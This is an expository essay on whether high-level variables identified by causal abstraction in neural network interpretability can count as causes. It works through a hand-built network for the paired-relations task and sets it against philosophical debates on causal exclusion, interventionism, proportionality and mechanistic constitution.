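# Causal abstraction in interpretability: can a high-level variable cause behaviour when lower-level features constitute it?

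## The question and the terms it needs

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple causal description of a system is faithful to a more detailed one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings, use the theory to connect two descriptions of the same network. One is the arithmetic, a very large collection of numbers, each calculated from earlier ones. The other is a short procedure in human terms, such as "check whether these two items match, then use the result". When the two descriptions fit together in the way the theory requires, researchers conclude that the network carries out the procedure, and they cite the procedure's steps as causes of the network's output. But each step consists of pieces of the arithmetic, and it is not obvious that a thing can cause an outcome when its parts already suffice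 for that outcome.

### The paired-relations task

A small task is enough to state the problem. A subject sees two pairs of items and says whether both pairs show the same relation. The right answer is "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) get a "yes", while (A, B, C, C) gets a "no".

The task, which the technical literature calls hierarchical equality, comes from psychology. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, trace this form of it to the psychologist David Premack, who introduced it in 1983. Psychologists have used it to test abstract thought, because the subject must recognise a relation between relations. Humans succeed at it, and chimpanzees and two-year-old children succeed with explicit symbolic help. Pigeons and other primates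 have not shown success.

The obvious procedure for solving the task with items w, x, y and z takes three comparisons. P records whether w and x are the same, Q records whether y and z are the same, and the answer R is "yes" exactly when P and Q agree. Other procedures also get every answer right. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) consider two of them in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. In one, the only intermediate step is checking whether w and x are the same. In the other, the system stores the identity of w and leaves all the comparisons to the end. We therefore can't tell from correct answers alone which procedure a system follows, and have to examine its internal workings to find out.

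Geiger, Wu and colleagues looked inside a network that solves the task and concluded that it encodes "an abstract equality relation". On this reading, the network outputs "yes" for (A, A, B, B) partly because an internal variable, P, has the value "same".

A network contains only numbers and operations on numbers. P's having the value "same" consists entirely in certain numbers inside the network being as they are. Those numbers, together with the others at the same stage of the computation, already determine the output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, grant that in an obvious sense researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, since vectors, weights and activation functions account for every aspect of its behaviour. It is then hard to see what is left for P to cause. Philosophers of mind have developed this worry into the exclusion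 argument.

### Activations, features and circuits

A neural network is a series of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights learned in training, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the total. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. The number a unit produces on a given input is its **activation**.

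Geiger and colleagues give a hand-built network for the paired-relations task that is small enough to follow on paper. Let the items be the numbers 0 and 1. Two units in the first layer after the input deal with the first pair:

h₁ = max(0, w − x)

h₂ = max(0, x − w)

If w is 1 and x is 0, the two activations are 1 and 0. If the items match, both activations are 0.

A **hidden state** is the list of activations in a layer between the input and output. The hand-built network has two further units that treat y and z the same way, so its hidden state at this layer has four numbers. For the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the hidden state is (1, 0, 0, 0). Language models have much longer hidden states. In BERT, an early language model, each piece of text has a hidden state of 768 numbers at every layer.

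A **feature** is a pattern of activation that researchers treat as a unit of the network's computation. It is often a direction in the hidden state, meaning a weighted combination of activations, much as north-east is a combination of north and east. In the hand-built network, neither h₁ nor h₂ alone is enough to tell whether the first pair matches. For example, h₁ is 0 for a match, but it is also 0 when w is 0 and x is 1. The sum h₁ + h₂ is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, so the direction that weights both units equally is a feature for "the first pair differs". Features in trained networks span many units, and a single unit commonly takes part in several features, so Geiger and colleagues consider individual activations insufficient as units of analysis. They also caution that some features may not be directions.

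A **circuit** is a set of features and the weights that connect them. An introductory article from the Stanford AI Lab describes circuit-based explanation as the view that networks consist of understandable features connected by weights. In the hand-built network, the feature for the first pair, the feature for the second pair and the weights from both to the output form a circuit for the task.

### Causal models and interventions

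A **causal model** consists of a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a function for each variable that gives its value from the values of the variables it depends on. The three-comparison procedure is a causal model with the variables w, x, y, z, P, Q and R. To run it, we set the four items and work forward to R.

The network is also a causal model. Its variables are activations, and its functions are the weighted sums followed by ReLU. The same system therefore has two causal models. A low-level variable is a quantity in the network itself, such as h₁. A high-level variable is a quantity in the simpler model, such as P, whose value depends entirely on a set of low-level variables. The alignment map is the function from low-level states to high-level values. In the hand-built network, P is "same" if h₁ equals h₂ and "different" if not.

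| First pair (w, x) | Activations (h₁, h₂) | Value of P |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | same |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | same |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | different |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | different |

A realiser of a value of P is a low-level setting that gives P that value. In this network, "same" has one realiser and "different" has two.

An **intervention** sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Formally, the researcher replaces the function that computes the variable with a constant. On the input (A, B, C, C), P is "different", Q is "same" and the procedure answers "no". If the researcher sets P to "same" without changing the items, the answer becomes "yes".

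Many philosophers of science define causation through such operations. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner count X as a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while all other variables in the system stay fixed. Meeting this definition takes more than finding information about X inside a network. Millière and Buckner compare finding such information to recovering a word from the ripples made by block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough instrument might manage it, but that would be no evidence that the pond represents the word.

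In an **interchange intervention**, the researcher runs a network on a base input but gives some internal part the value it takes on a second input, the source. The Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, on the hypothesis that it adds the first two and then the third. The base input 1, 3, 5 has a partial sum of 4 and a total of 9. The source input 4, 5, 6 has a partial sum of 9. Under the hypothesis, replacing the 4 with this 9 should give 9 + 5, or 14. To test whether a particular hidden unit holds the partial sum, the researcher copies its activation from the source run into the base run. An output of 14 is evidence that the unit does hold it.

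The same operation works on the paired-relations task. With the base input (1, 0, 1, 1), the hand-built network has the hidden state (1, 0, 0, 0) and the answer is "no". For a source input whose first pair matches, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. Swapping these values into the base run changes the hidden state to (0, 0, 0, 0), the state that two matching pairs produce, and the answer becomes "yes". The three-comparison procedure gives the same answer when P changes from "different" to "same".

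### Supervenience and constitution

Two terms from philosophy describe how P relates to the activations. The weaker is **supervenience**, a relation of covariation. The slogan in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) is that "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". In an example from Bennett's *Supervenience* (2025), two tables cannot differ in how solid they are unless they also differ in their atomic structure. P supervenes on h₁ and h₂ because its value cannot change while both activations stay the same. The reverse does not hold, since the activations can go from (1, 0) to (0, 1) while P remains "different".

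Supervenience does not explain why the covariation holds. In Bennett's example, a circle's area and radius supervene on each other, although they cannot each determine the other. Philosophers also disagree about whether supervening properties are something additional to their base. Some think they are not, because they come automatically with the base. There is less room for dispute about P, because the alignment map defines its value as a function of the activations.

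**Constitution** is the relation between a whole's behaviour and the behaviour of the parts that make it up. The movement of a clock's gears and hands constitutes the clock's keeping time, whereas winding the spring causes the clock to run. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, describe how the philosopher Carl Craver distinguishes constitution from causation. On his account, causes and effects do not overlap in space and time, and effects depend on their causes but not the reverse. A whole and its parts do overlap, and the dependence between them runs both ways. Most philosophers who write about mechanisms hold that constitution is not a kind of causation, though they dispute the details.

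### Three claims

We can use these terms to split the statement "the network answered 'yes' because the first pair was the same" into three claims about what happened inside the network.

- The low-level causal claim: the activations that make up the feature cause the output.
- The constitution claim: those activations constitute the high-level variable's having the value it has.
- The high-level causal claim: the high-level variable's having that value causes the output.

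In the hand-built network, the low-level causal claim describes how h₁ and h₂ affect later units, and we can check it by changing the two numbers and repeating the arithmetic. The constitution claim concerns a single moment. When h₁ and h₂ are both 0, P is thereby "same", with no further computation. The high-level causal claim is that P causes the output. People make this kind of claim when they cite a concept to explain an output. P could have had the same value in a network with quite different numbers.

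Ordinary explanatory language makes the three easy to confuse. The minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) is typical. It says that a mechanism consists of parts whose activities and interactions, suitably organised, are "responsible for" a phenomenon. The entry explains that this phrase may mean that the mechanism produces the phenomenon at the end of a causal process, or that it underlies the phenomenon as parts underlie a whole. The sentence "these activations are responsible for the network's judgement of sameness" has the same ambiguity. It could mean that the activations cause a later judgement, or that the judgement consists of them.

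The word "output" also needs care because it may refer to the answer "yes" in the high-level model or to the activation of the network's last unit. Craver and Bechtel, two philosophers of science, argue that causal relations hold only within a level, and that apparent causation between levels combines causation within a level with constitution across levels. On their view, a statement that P caused the answer "yes" could be an ordinary causal claim, while a statement that P caused the last unit's activation would have to combine a causal claim with a constitution claim.

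Anyone who explains a model's output by citing a concept needs to know which claims hold. People ask for such explanations because their questions are about concepts. The Stanford AI Lab mentions whether a model treats all groups fairly and whether it is safe to deploy, and a list of activations does not answer either question. Suppose an auditor reports that a lending model refused an applicant because of an internal variable for "lives in a poor district". If that variable is the cause, the model should treat other applicants with the same value the same way, other things being equal, even where the underlying activations differ. If the refusal depended on details of the activations that vary from one realiser to another, the report will mislead the lender about the next case. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the same issue with a child who has solved the paired-relations task using shapes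 and faces. If the child used a general variable for "same", and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, the child should also solve the task with arrows.

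## Whether a variable made of others can be a cause

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who gave the exclusion argument its best-known form, applied it to minds. According to the argument, if a brain state is enough to make someone's arm move, the decision to move it doesn't cause the movement. The same reasoning counts against the claim that P causes the network's output.

### Kim's exclusion argument

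The argument has four premises. *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience* (Gebharter and Sekatskaya, 2024) gives them for mental and physical states, and we can restate them for the hand-built network. Let H be the pair of activations (h₁, h₂) on which P supervenes, and let "output" mean the activation of the network's last unit.

| Premise | Mind and brain | The network |
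|---|---|---|
| Distinctness | Mental states are not identical to physical states. | P is not identical to H. |
| Supervenience | A mental state cannot change unless a physical state changes. | P cannot change unless H changes. |
| Sufficiency | Every physical state has a sufficient physical cause. | H and the rest of the hidden state are enough to fix the output. |
| No systematic overdetermination | Physical states do not regularly have a second, separate cause. | The output does not have P as a second, separate cause on every run. |
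| Conclusion | Mental states cause nothing. | P does not cause the output. |

The case for treating P and H as distinct is that P can keep one value while H changes, since both (1, 0) and (0, 1) realise "different". If P were H under another name, P would cause whatever H causes and the two would not compete as causes. Sufficiency is true by construction in a network, because the output can be calculated from the hidden state and the weights, whereas for the brain it is a substantial thesis about physics.

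An effect is overdetermined when it has more than one sufficient cause, as when two members of a firing squad hit the victim at the same time. Baumgartner (2009), in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, gives two reasons for ruling this out. First, overdetermination is rare, so it would be odd if it occurred every time a low-level cause was accompanied by a high-level one. Second, overdetermining causes normally reach their effect by independent routes, and P has no route to the output that is independent of H. Kim objected that only one causal process is under way, and that the high-level property's contribution to it is "totally mysterious".

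### Woodward's definitions of cause and intervention

List and Menzies (2009) point out in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* that the debate over Kim's argument has seldom drawn on a worked-out theory of causation. Many of Kim's opponents have turned to interventionism, which the philosopher James Woodward set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Millière and Buckner apply its definition of a direct cause to neural networks. X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while all other variables stay fixed. Woodward's full definition, M, specifies that the other variables are those in a chosen set V, and it also covers indirect causes. X is a contributing cause of Y if and only if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y, and some intervention on X would change Y while every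 variable in V outside that chain stays fixed at some value. X is a cause of Y if it is a direct or a contributing cause.

A companion definition, IV, states what an intervention is. A variable I counts as an intervention variable for X, relative to an outcome Y, exactly when it meets four conditions:

1. I causes X.
2. I can switch off X's other causes. At certain values of I, X depends on I alone.
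3. Each causal path from I to Y passes through X.
4. I is statistically independent of every variable that causes Y along a path avoiding X.

An intervention on a variable X occurs when another variable, I, takes a value that sets the value of X. In a drug trial, for example, a coin toss decides who takes the drug, overriding the patients' own preferences. The toss affects recovery only through the drug, and it isn't correlated with anything else that affects recovery, such as age or diet.

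### Why P fails the test

Some philosophers, including Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober, expected interventionism to vindicate high-level causes. Baumgartner argued that the 2003 definitions rule them out. Applied to the network, the argument assumes M and IV, the supervenience of P on H, the distinctness of P from H, and the fact that H is a cause of the output. It then runs as follows:

1. Supervenience is not a causal relation, so H affects the output along a path that does not include P.
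2. By condition 4 of IV, an intervention on P must therefore be statistically independent of H.
3. Every change in P comes with a change in H.
4. Nothing can change P and also be independent of H, so no intervention on P with respect to the output is possible.
5. Under M, X causes Y only if an intervention on X is possible. P is therefore not a cause of the output.

For the base input (1, 0, 1, 1), H is (1, 0), P is "different" and the network outputs "no". To test P by these definitions, a researcher would have to change P to "same" while leaving H at (1, 0). This is impossible in principle, because the alignment map assigns "different" to (1, 0). The researcher can change H to (0, 0), which changes the output to "yes". But H is itself a cause of the output, so this change is not an intervention on P.

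Baumgartner's argument needs weaker premises than Kim's. It requires H to be only a cause of the output, not a sufficient one, and it sets no limit on how common overdetermination is. Suppose one neuron's firing makes two others fire, and either of those is enough to make a fourth fire. An experimenter can turn one of the middle neurons on and off while keeping the other silent, so under M both are causes of the fourth neuron's firing. But an experimenter can't change H while holding P fixed, because P constitutes H.

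Leaving H out of the set V does not help. M is relative to a set of variables but IV is not, so an intervention on P must be independent of H whether or not H appears in the model. Making IV relative to V as well would allow an intervention on P, but it would also allow obvious mistakes. Suppose hot weather leads a town to turn on its fountains and leads people to swim, and some of them drown. In a model that omits the weather, the decision to turn on the fountains would qualify as an intervention, and the fountains would count as a cause of drowning.

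### Woodward's revision

Woodward discussed Kim's argument in a 2008 paper, before Baumgartner's had appeared. He treated a causal claim as ill-defined if the interventions it requires are logically, conceptually or perhaps metaphysically impossible. On this view, Baumgartner cannot conclude that "P causes the output" is false. But, as Baumgartner objected, the claim is then either meaningless or outside the theory's scope, which doesn't help someone who thinks it is true.

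Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replied to Baumgartner and other critics by taking a different line. Exclusion arguments, on this account, make a mistake about what a researcher should hold fixed. The revised definition of an intervention, IV*, keeps the first two conditions and relaxes the others:

- 3*. Each causal path from I to Y passes through X, or else through a variable that supervenience or definition links to X.
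- 4*. I is statistically independent of every cause of Y, except for causes on paths of those two kinds.

The revised definition of a cause, M*, makes the same exemption. X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible IV* intervention on X would change Y or Y's probability distribution while all other variables in V stay fixed, except those related to X or Y by supervenience or definition. For a contributing cause, M* also exempts variables on the paths from those related variables to Y. Woodward described these changes but didn't write out M*. This version follows the reconstruction in Baumgartner (2013), *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*.

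Under M* and IV*, changing H from (1, 0) to (0, 0) is a legitimate intervention on P. The answer changes from "no" to "yes", so P is a cause of the answer. The same reasoning applies to interchange interventions in general, since they change a high-level variable by changing its realiser.

Woodward defends the exemption with examples in which holding the base fixed would be the wrong control. Total cholesterol is the sum of high-density cholesterol, which protects against heart disease, and low-density cholesterol, which promotes it. Nobody can change the total while holding both components fixed, but it would be absurd to conclude from this that total cholesterol has no effect on the heart. Similarly, a medical researcher cannot give patients a drug without also giving them its chemical constituents, but she does not conclude from this that the drug is ineffective.

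### Whether the revision can be tested

Baumgartner doubts that these examples resemble the disputed case. Total cholesterol is nothing more than its two components, so there is no second cause to confuse with the first. The medical researcher also assumes a single process from pill to recovery, which she can describe in more or less detail. Kim's opponents typically hold that mental properties are irreducible, and some add that these properties have causal powers of their own. Their view involves two causes, and with any other pair of irreducible properties we would insist on holding one fixed while testing the other. Baumgartner finds no good argument that supervenience makes this unnecessary.

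The deeper objection is that no experiment could show whether P is a cause. H and P might both cause the output, or H alone might cause it, with P an epiphenomenon, a by-product that has no effect on the output. These hypotheses make different predictions only about what happens when P changes and H does not, which is impossible. Every possible experiment therefore fits both, yet M* always favours the first. If M* is a claim about the world, it begs the question by ruling out epiphenomena without evidence. If it is a convention for drawing causal diagrams, it is harmless but does not show that P is a cause. A convention of drawing as few arrows as possible would be just as good, and under it P would never get an arrow.

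According to Baumgartner, Woodward answers that the two hypotheses do not really differ. Interventionists hold that every causal difference is a difference in what would happen under some intervention, so the question of which diagram is true is ill-posed. This position is consistent, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks that epiphenomena are possible.

In a later paper, *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward asks whether low-level details still matter to an effect once the value of the high-level variable is fixed. If they do not, the effect is conditionally independent of them. This gives the high-level claim a test that it could fail in an experiment. For instance, very many arrangements of molecules give a gas the same temperature, and the differences between them make almost no difference to its pressure. We can run the same check on the network. Changing H from (1, 0) to (0,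 1) leaves P at "different", and the answer stays "no". If the answer had changed, P would not have been a cause by Woodward's standard, which requires all or nearly all the low-level states that realise a value to have the same effect.

This check cannot refute someone who thinks that P is epiphenomenal, but it does distinguish high-level variables that summarise the low-level causes correctly from those that do not. That distinction matters more for predicting what a network will do. Woodward concludes only that we may cite a high-level cause when we lose nothing by doing so, and that a low-level explanation, where we can get one, need not be any worse.

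*Mental Causation by Causal Modelling*, a chapter in the Cambridge University Press book *Mental Causation*, argues that interventionism and similar theories can accommodate mental causes if we build the causal models in a somewhat unorthodox way. It treats counterfactual dependence as sufficient for causation, so roughly, X causes Y if Y would have been different had X been different. The chapter notes that this has an awkward consequence when someone holds an aluminium ladder against a power line and is electrocuted. The ladder's opacity counts as a cause of the electrocution, because the properties that make the ladder opaque overlap with those that make it conduct. The chapter finds problems with conditions on causation that would exclude opacity, and relies instead on a separate test of explanatory relevance. Interpretability researchers run a similar risk when two concepts share the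 same activations, because changing those activations may seem to confirm either concept as the cause.

### Proportionality and difference-making

A different reply to Kim is that the high-level property is often the better candidate for the cause. The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagines a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things. It sees a crimson target and pecks. Being crimson was enough to make it peck, so by Kim's reasoning the target's being red was not a cause. Yablo thinks the cause was the target's being red rather than its being crimson, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet target. In his view, causes must be proportional to their effects, and being crimson is too specific to be proportional to the pecking.

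Yablo's constraint uses the idea of screening off. Red screens off crimson from pecking because a target that was red but not crimson would still have drawn a peck. A property is proportional to an effect if it screens off its own more specific versions and no more general property screens it off. The pigeon ignores blue targets, so being coloured does not screen off being red, and red is proportional to the pecking.

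List and Menzies turn this into a general account of causation as difference-making. The presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G if and only if two counterfactuals are true:

- If F were present, G would be present.
- If F were absent, G would be absent.

We evaluate the conditional in each test by considering the possible situations most similar to the actual one in which its "if" clause holds. Suppose that a drug cures an illness at any dose of 150 mg or more, but at no lower dose, and that a patient recovers after taking 150 mg. "At least 150 mg" passes both tests. "Exactly 150 mg" fails the second, because the patient would also have recovered after taking 200 mg. "More than 50 mg" fails the first, because the patient would not have recovered after taking 100 mg.

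List and Menzies also apply the account to real neurons. Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded from a region of monkeys' brains that encodes intentions to reach. Their program used the firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy. Many different sequences of firing produce the same average rate, so many firing patterns can realise the same intention. If the monkey had had the same intention with a different firing pattern, it would still have reached for the same target, so on this account the intention made the difference rather than the particular firing pattern.

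List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion, because the high-level cause excludes the low-level one. A low-level cause can also exclude a high-level one. If the pigeon has learned to peck only at crimson, it would ignore a scarlet target, so the target's being crimson makes a difference and its being red does not. In some systems both properties make a difference. When the high-level property makes a difference, its realiser also does if and only if the effect would be absent in all the closest situations that have the high-level property but a different realiser. Whether one level excludes the other is therefore an empirical question about each system.

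Kim replied to accounts of this kind that causation is the production of an effect, a stronger relation than counterfactual dependence. List and Menzies answer that nobody has explained production adequately. If it means only that the effect reliably follows, then a man's taking a contraceptive pill produces his not becoming pregnant. Kim's side has a better case in a neural network, where production could mean the arithmetic itself. The network multiplies h₁ and h₂ by its weights and passes the results to the next layer, and no operation takes P as an input.

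Interventionists also disagree about proportionality. Woodward (2014), in *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument*, treats exclusion differently from List and Menzies, partly over the role of proportionality in characterising causation. As Baumgartner describes the interventionist position, proportionality matters to causal explanation but is not part of the definition of a cause. On this view, crimson could be a cause of the pecking even though red explains it better.

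### Probabilistic supervenience

Gebharter and Sekatskaya first strengthen Baumgartner's argument by deriving a contradiction even under a restriction that some interventionists place on M. These interventionists apply M only to sets of variables that researchers could manipulate independently, in any combination, which keeps P and H out of the same set. Suppose P causes some effect E. If H replaces P in the set, H also turns out to cause E, because H has to change whenever P does. For the same reason, anything that intervenes on P also causes H. It therefore affects E along a path that avoids P, so it is not an intervention on P after all. E can be any variable, including a high-level one, so reinterpreting "output" as the answer R in the three-comparison procedure would not help.

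They respond by weakening supervenience. Under strict supervenience, each low-level state fixes the high-level value with probability 1. Probabilistic supervenience requires only that every high-level value has some realiser, and that any two high-level values differ in how probable they make at least one low-level state. In their example, a high-level variable has the values m₁ and m₂, and four equally likely low-level states give m₁ with probabilities 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The first three states are compatible with either value, so an intervention could change m₁ to m₂ while the low-level state stayed the same, and Baumgartner's argument would no longer hold.

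But if such a change altered a physical effect, the physical causes would not have been sufficient for it. Gebharter and Sekatskaya acknowledge this and suggest that a defender of mental causation could either deny that physical causes are sufficient for physical effects or hold that mental states cause only other mental states.

Neither option rescues P, because the alignment map is a function and each state of H gives exactly one value of P. P can seem to vary while its base stays fixed if a researcher tracks too few activations. When h₁ is 0, for example, whether the first pair matches depends on h₂. Once the researcher includes h₂ in the base, P strictly supervenes on it.

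### What each view says about P

On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the network answers "no". The views give different verdicts on whether P's being "different" caused that answer.

| View | Did P cause the "no"? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kim | Not if P is distinct from H | H and the rest of the hidden state were enough |
| Woodward's M and IV | No | Nobody can change P without changing H |
| Woodward's M* and IV* | Yes | Changing P to "same" changes the answer |
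| Baumgartner, if P reduces to H | Yes, by way of H | The two causal claims describe one mechanism |
| List and Menzies | Yes | With P "same", the answer would have been "yes" |
| Gebharter and Sekatskaya | Not if P is distinct from H | P supervenes strictly on H |

Baumgartner's treatment of cholesterol applies closely to P. Total cholesterol is a sum of two quantities, and P is "different" exactly when the sum h₁ + h₂ is 1. If total cholesterol is reducible because of how we define it, P seems to be reducible too. The distinctness premise then fails, and researchers can call P a cause as long as they do not attribute to it effects that its activations lack. A defender of distinctness could reply that P might have had the same value in a network without h₁ or h₂. That is a good reason to think that the concept "the first pair differs" is more general than this network's activations, but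 a weaker reason to think that P has effects of its own within this network.

On List and Menzies's account, P is a cause, but whether H is also a cause depends on which alternative situations are closest to the actual one. If H had not been (1, 0), it could have been (0, 1) or (0, 0). If both are equally close, the answer might still have been "no", so H made no difference and P excludes it as a cause. If closeness means changing as few activations as possible, (0, 0) is the closest alternative, because it changes one activation and (0, 1) changes two. The answer would then have been "yes", so both P and H are causes. List and Menzies lean towards treating different realisers as equally close, because they think high-level causal relations in the special sciences typically have to survive a change of realiser. *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument* traces part of Woodward's disagreement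 with Menzies to different assumptions about the semantics of counterfactuals.

The choice doesn't matter when P is "same". Only one value of H, (0, 0), realises "same" in this network, so either both values make a difference to the answer or neither does.

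## Telling constitution from causation by experiment

In the hand-built network, the alignment map specifies which activations constitute P. Biologists have no such map for an organism, so they have to find out by experiment which of its parts constitute the behaviour they want to explain. These experiments look much like the ones they use to find causes, and philosophers of science disagree about whether such an experiment can ever show that a part constitutes a behaviour rather than causing it.

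### The marks of constitution

In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter use the example of the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Cells in the pulvini, the joints at the base of the leaves, suddenly release potassium ions, the pressure inside the cells drops, and their tissue collapses. Each of these events causes the next, and together they constitute the leaves' movement.

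Constitution has four marks:

- Supervenience: the movement cannot change unless at least one of the events in the cells changes.
- Overlap in space and time: the events in the cells happen inside the moving plant, while it moves.
- Non-redundancy: each constituent makes a difference to the movement in at least some circumstances. A part of the plant that never does so is not a constituent.
- Non-causal dependence: the movement depends on the events in the cells, but they do not cause it.

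Only the claim that a whole and its parts depend on each other non-causally is controversial. Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, give two main reasons for it. First, a whole overlaps with its parts, as a clock does with its gears. Second, causes come before their effects, whereas a whole and its parts change together. If the release of ions and the movement simultaneously caused each other, each would have to happen before the other.

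Craver and Bechtel also explain why people are tempted to speak of wholes acting on their parts. When a man starts to play tennis, activity at the junctions between his nerves and muscles causes later changes in his muscle cells, which begin to use more glucose. That activity is part of playing tennis, so it can seem as if the whole person had acted on his own cells.

Craver and Bechtel concede that none of their arguments is decisive, since someone could adopt a broader notion of causation. Bert Leuridan (2012) argued that Craver's own commitments require a broader notion, because he relies on Woodward's theory of causation. Under that theory, if interventions on the whole change the part and vice versa, each causes the other. Constitution would then be a two-way form of causation between levels. Baumgartner and Gebharter think this is a powerful case, but they point out that the result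 is unusual because the plant's movement and its cells would form a causal loop, with influence passing instantly between a thing and its own parts.

### Mutual manipulability

Craver modelled his test for constitution, which he set out in *Explaining the Brain* (2007), on the work of neuroscientists. In bottom-up experiments, they damage or stimulate a part and observe the whole. In top-down experiments, they engage the whole in some task and record what the part does, as when a scanner measures blood flow in the brain during a memory test. According to Craver's mutual manipulability criterion, a component's behaviour is constitutively relevant to the behaviour of a system if three conditions hold, where an ideal intervention is one that meets Woodward's original definition:

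1. The component is part of the system.
2. Some ideal intervention on the component's behaviour changes the system's behaviour.
3. Some ideal intervention on the system's behaviour changes the component's behaviour.

For the mimosa, a drug that blocks potassium channels seems to be a suitable bottom-up intervention, and touching the plant a suitable top-down one.

Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, attribute the criterion's popularity partly to how well it seems to fit experimental practice in the life sciences. Craver also used the criterion to rule out candidate parts of a mechanism. For example, blood flow in the brain increases while someone performs a mental task, but preventing the increase would not stop the person from performing it, so Craver concluded that the increase is not part of the mechanism for the task.

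### Why no ideal intervention on the whole exists

Under Woodward's original definition, an intervention on a whole may change one of its constituents only through the whole. Baumgartner and Gebharter prove that no intervention can change a constituent this way. Suppose that touching a mimosa (I) is an ideal intervention on its movement (Ψ) with respect to its release of potassium (Φ), and that I changes Φ.

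1. An intervention on Ψ has to cause Ψ, so I causes Ψ.
2. Changing I also changes Φ, so by Woodward's definition I causes Φ.
3. There are three ways for I to cause both. The causal structure could be I → Ψ → Φ, or I → Φ → Ψ, or Ψ ← I → Φ.
4. Both I → Ψ → Φ and I → Φ → Ψ contain a causal link between Ψ and Φ. Constitution is not causal, so the structure must be Ψ ← I → Φ.
5. I therefore reaches Φ along a path that avoids Ψ, so it is not an ideal intervention on Ψ with respect to Φ. This contradicts the supposition.

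If a touch left Φ unchanged, the contradiction would not arise, but the touch would give no evidence that Φ is a constituent. A more precise stimulus would not solve the problem. The movement supervenes on events in the cells, so anything that changes the movement also changes some event in the cells. Every cause of the whole is therefore also a cause of a part.

The proof resembles Baumgartner's earlier argument that nobody can intervene on P with respect to the output, except that the outcome is now one of the whole's parts. It implies that nothing ever meets all three conditions of the criterion. If the conditions are necessary for constitution, then nothing constitutes anything. If they are only sufficient, as Craver maintains, the criterion gives no false results, but it can't identify any cases of constitution either.

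One solution is to drop the assumption that constitution is non-causal, as Leuridan does. This allows the structure I → Ψ → Φ. Another is to use Woodward's revised definitions, under which touching the plant counts as an intervention on its movement. But the touch also changes the potassium release, so those definitions make the movement a cause of the release, and the relation between them would be both causal and non-causal.

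Baumgartner and Gebharter repair the revised definitions by adding that X causes Y only if some possible intervention changes X at one time and Y at a strictly later time. They hold that a mechanism and its constituents always change over the same period, so neither can cause the other. The theory is consistent, but it depends on treating the whole movement as a single event. The potassium release comes before the tissue collapses, so it presumably also comes before the end of the movement. Beate Krickel has suggested saving Craver's criterion by using a separate variable for each phase of a system's behaviour.

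### Two models that predict the same results

Even with the time clause, any intervention that changes both the plant's movement and its cells is fat-handed, which means that it affects the outcome along more than one causal path. This creates a problem for interpreting the results. Suppose that researchers touch many mimosas and find that the movement and the potassium release always occur together. Two models fit this finding:

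- The constitution model: touch causes the movement and the release, and the release is part of what constitutes the movement.
- The common-cause model: touch causes the movement and the release, and nothing else connects them.

The two models predict the same correlations under every such intervention, so mutual manipulability is no evidence for constitution.

Baumgartner and Casini argue in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* that no crucial experiment for constitution is possible, even in a perfect laboratory. Several causal models often fit the same data equally well, but better experiments can, at least in principle, decide between them. An experimenter can change a suspected cause while holding everything else fixed, and can often block the effect after the cause has occurred. Neither is possible with a whole and its constituents, because the manipulation meant to reveal constitution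 is also a common cause of changes in both.

Baumgartner and Gebharter propose to use fat-handedness as evidence. A set of parts meets their fat-handedness criterion if every intervention on the whole, in Woodward's revised sense, is a common cause of the whole and at least one part in the set. They count parts as constituents if and only if the parts meet both this criterion and mutual manipulability. If the common-cause model were right, we would expect researchers to find a cause that moves the plant without affecting the cells. If they keep looking and never find one, only the constitution model explains why.

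This support can only be inductive, because the criterion covers every possible intervention and researchers can test only some of them. A single cause that moved the plant without affecting the cells would refute the claim that those cells constitute the movement. Repeated failure to find such a cause supports the claim but doesn't prove it, and the criterion does not specify how many failed searches are enough to accept the claim.

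Baumgartner and Casini later dropped mutual manipulability from the definition. On their No De-Coupling theory, constituents belong to a smallest set of parts such that every cause of the whole affects at least one of them, however many causes researchers add to the model. Requiring the smallest set excludes parts that merely change along with the whole. For example, a crash may stop a car and bend its ashtray, but it also damages the engine, so the car's motion stays coupled to the remaining parts when the ashtray is removed from the set.

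Some philosophers doubt that the common-cause model is a real alternative. Woodward argues that the effects of a common cause must be independently fixable, and a whole and its parts are not. Craver, Glennan and Povich argue similarly in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* that fat-handedness is a problem when an intervention changes two variables that could each have produced the effect independently. They add that fat-handedness is metaphysically necessary when the variables are a whole and its parts. Baumgartner and Casini reply that their own argument requires only that the two paths be different, so it does not depend on the term "common cause". The dispute is similar to the one over whether P might be an epiphenomenon.

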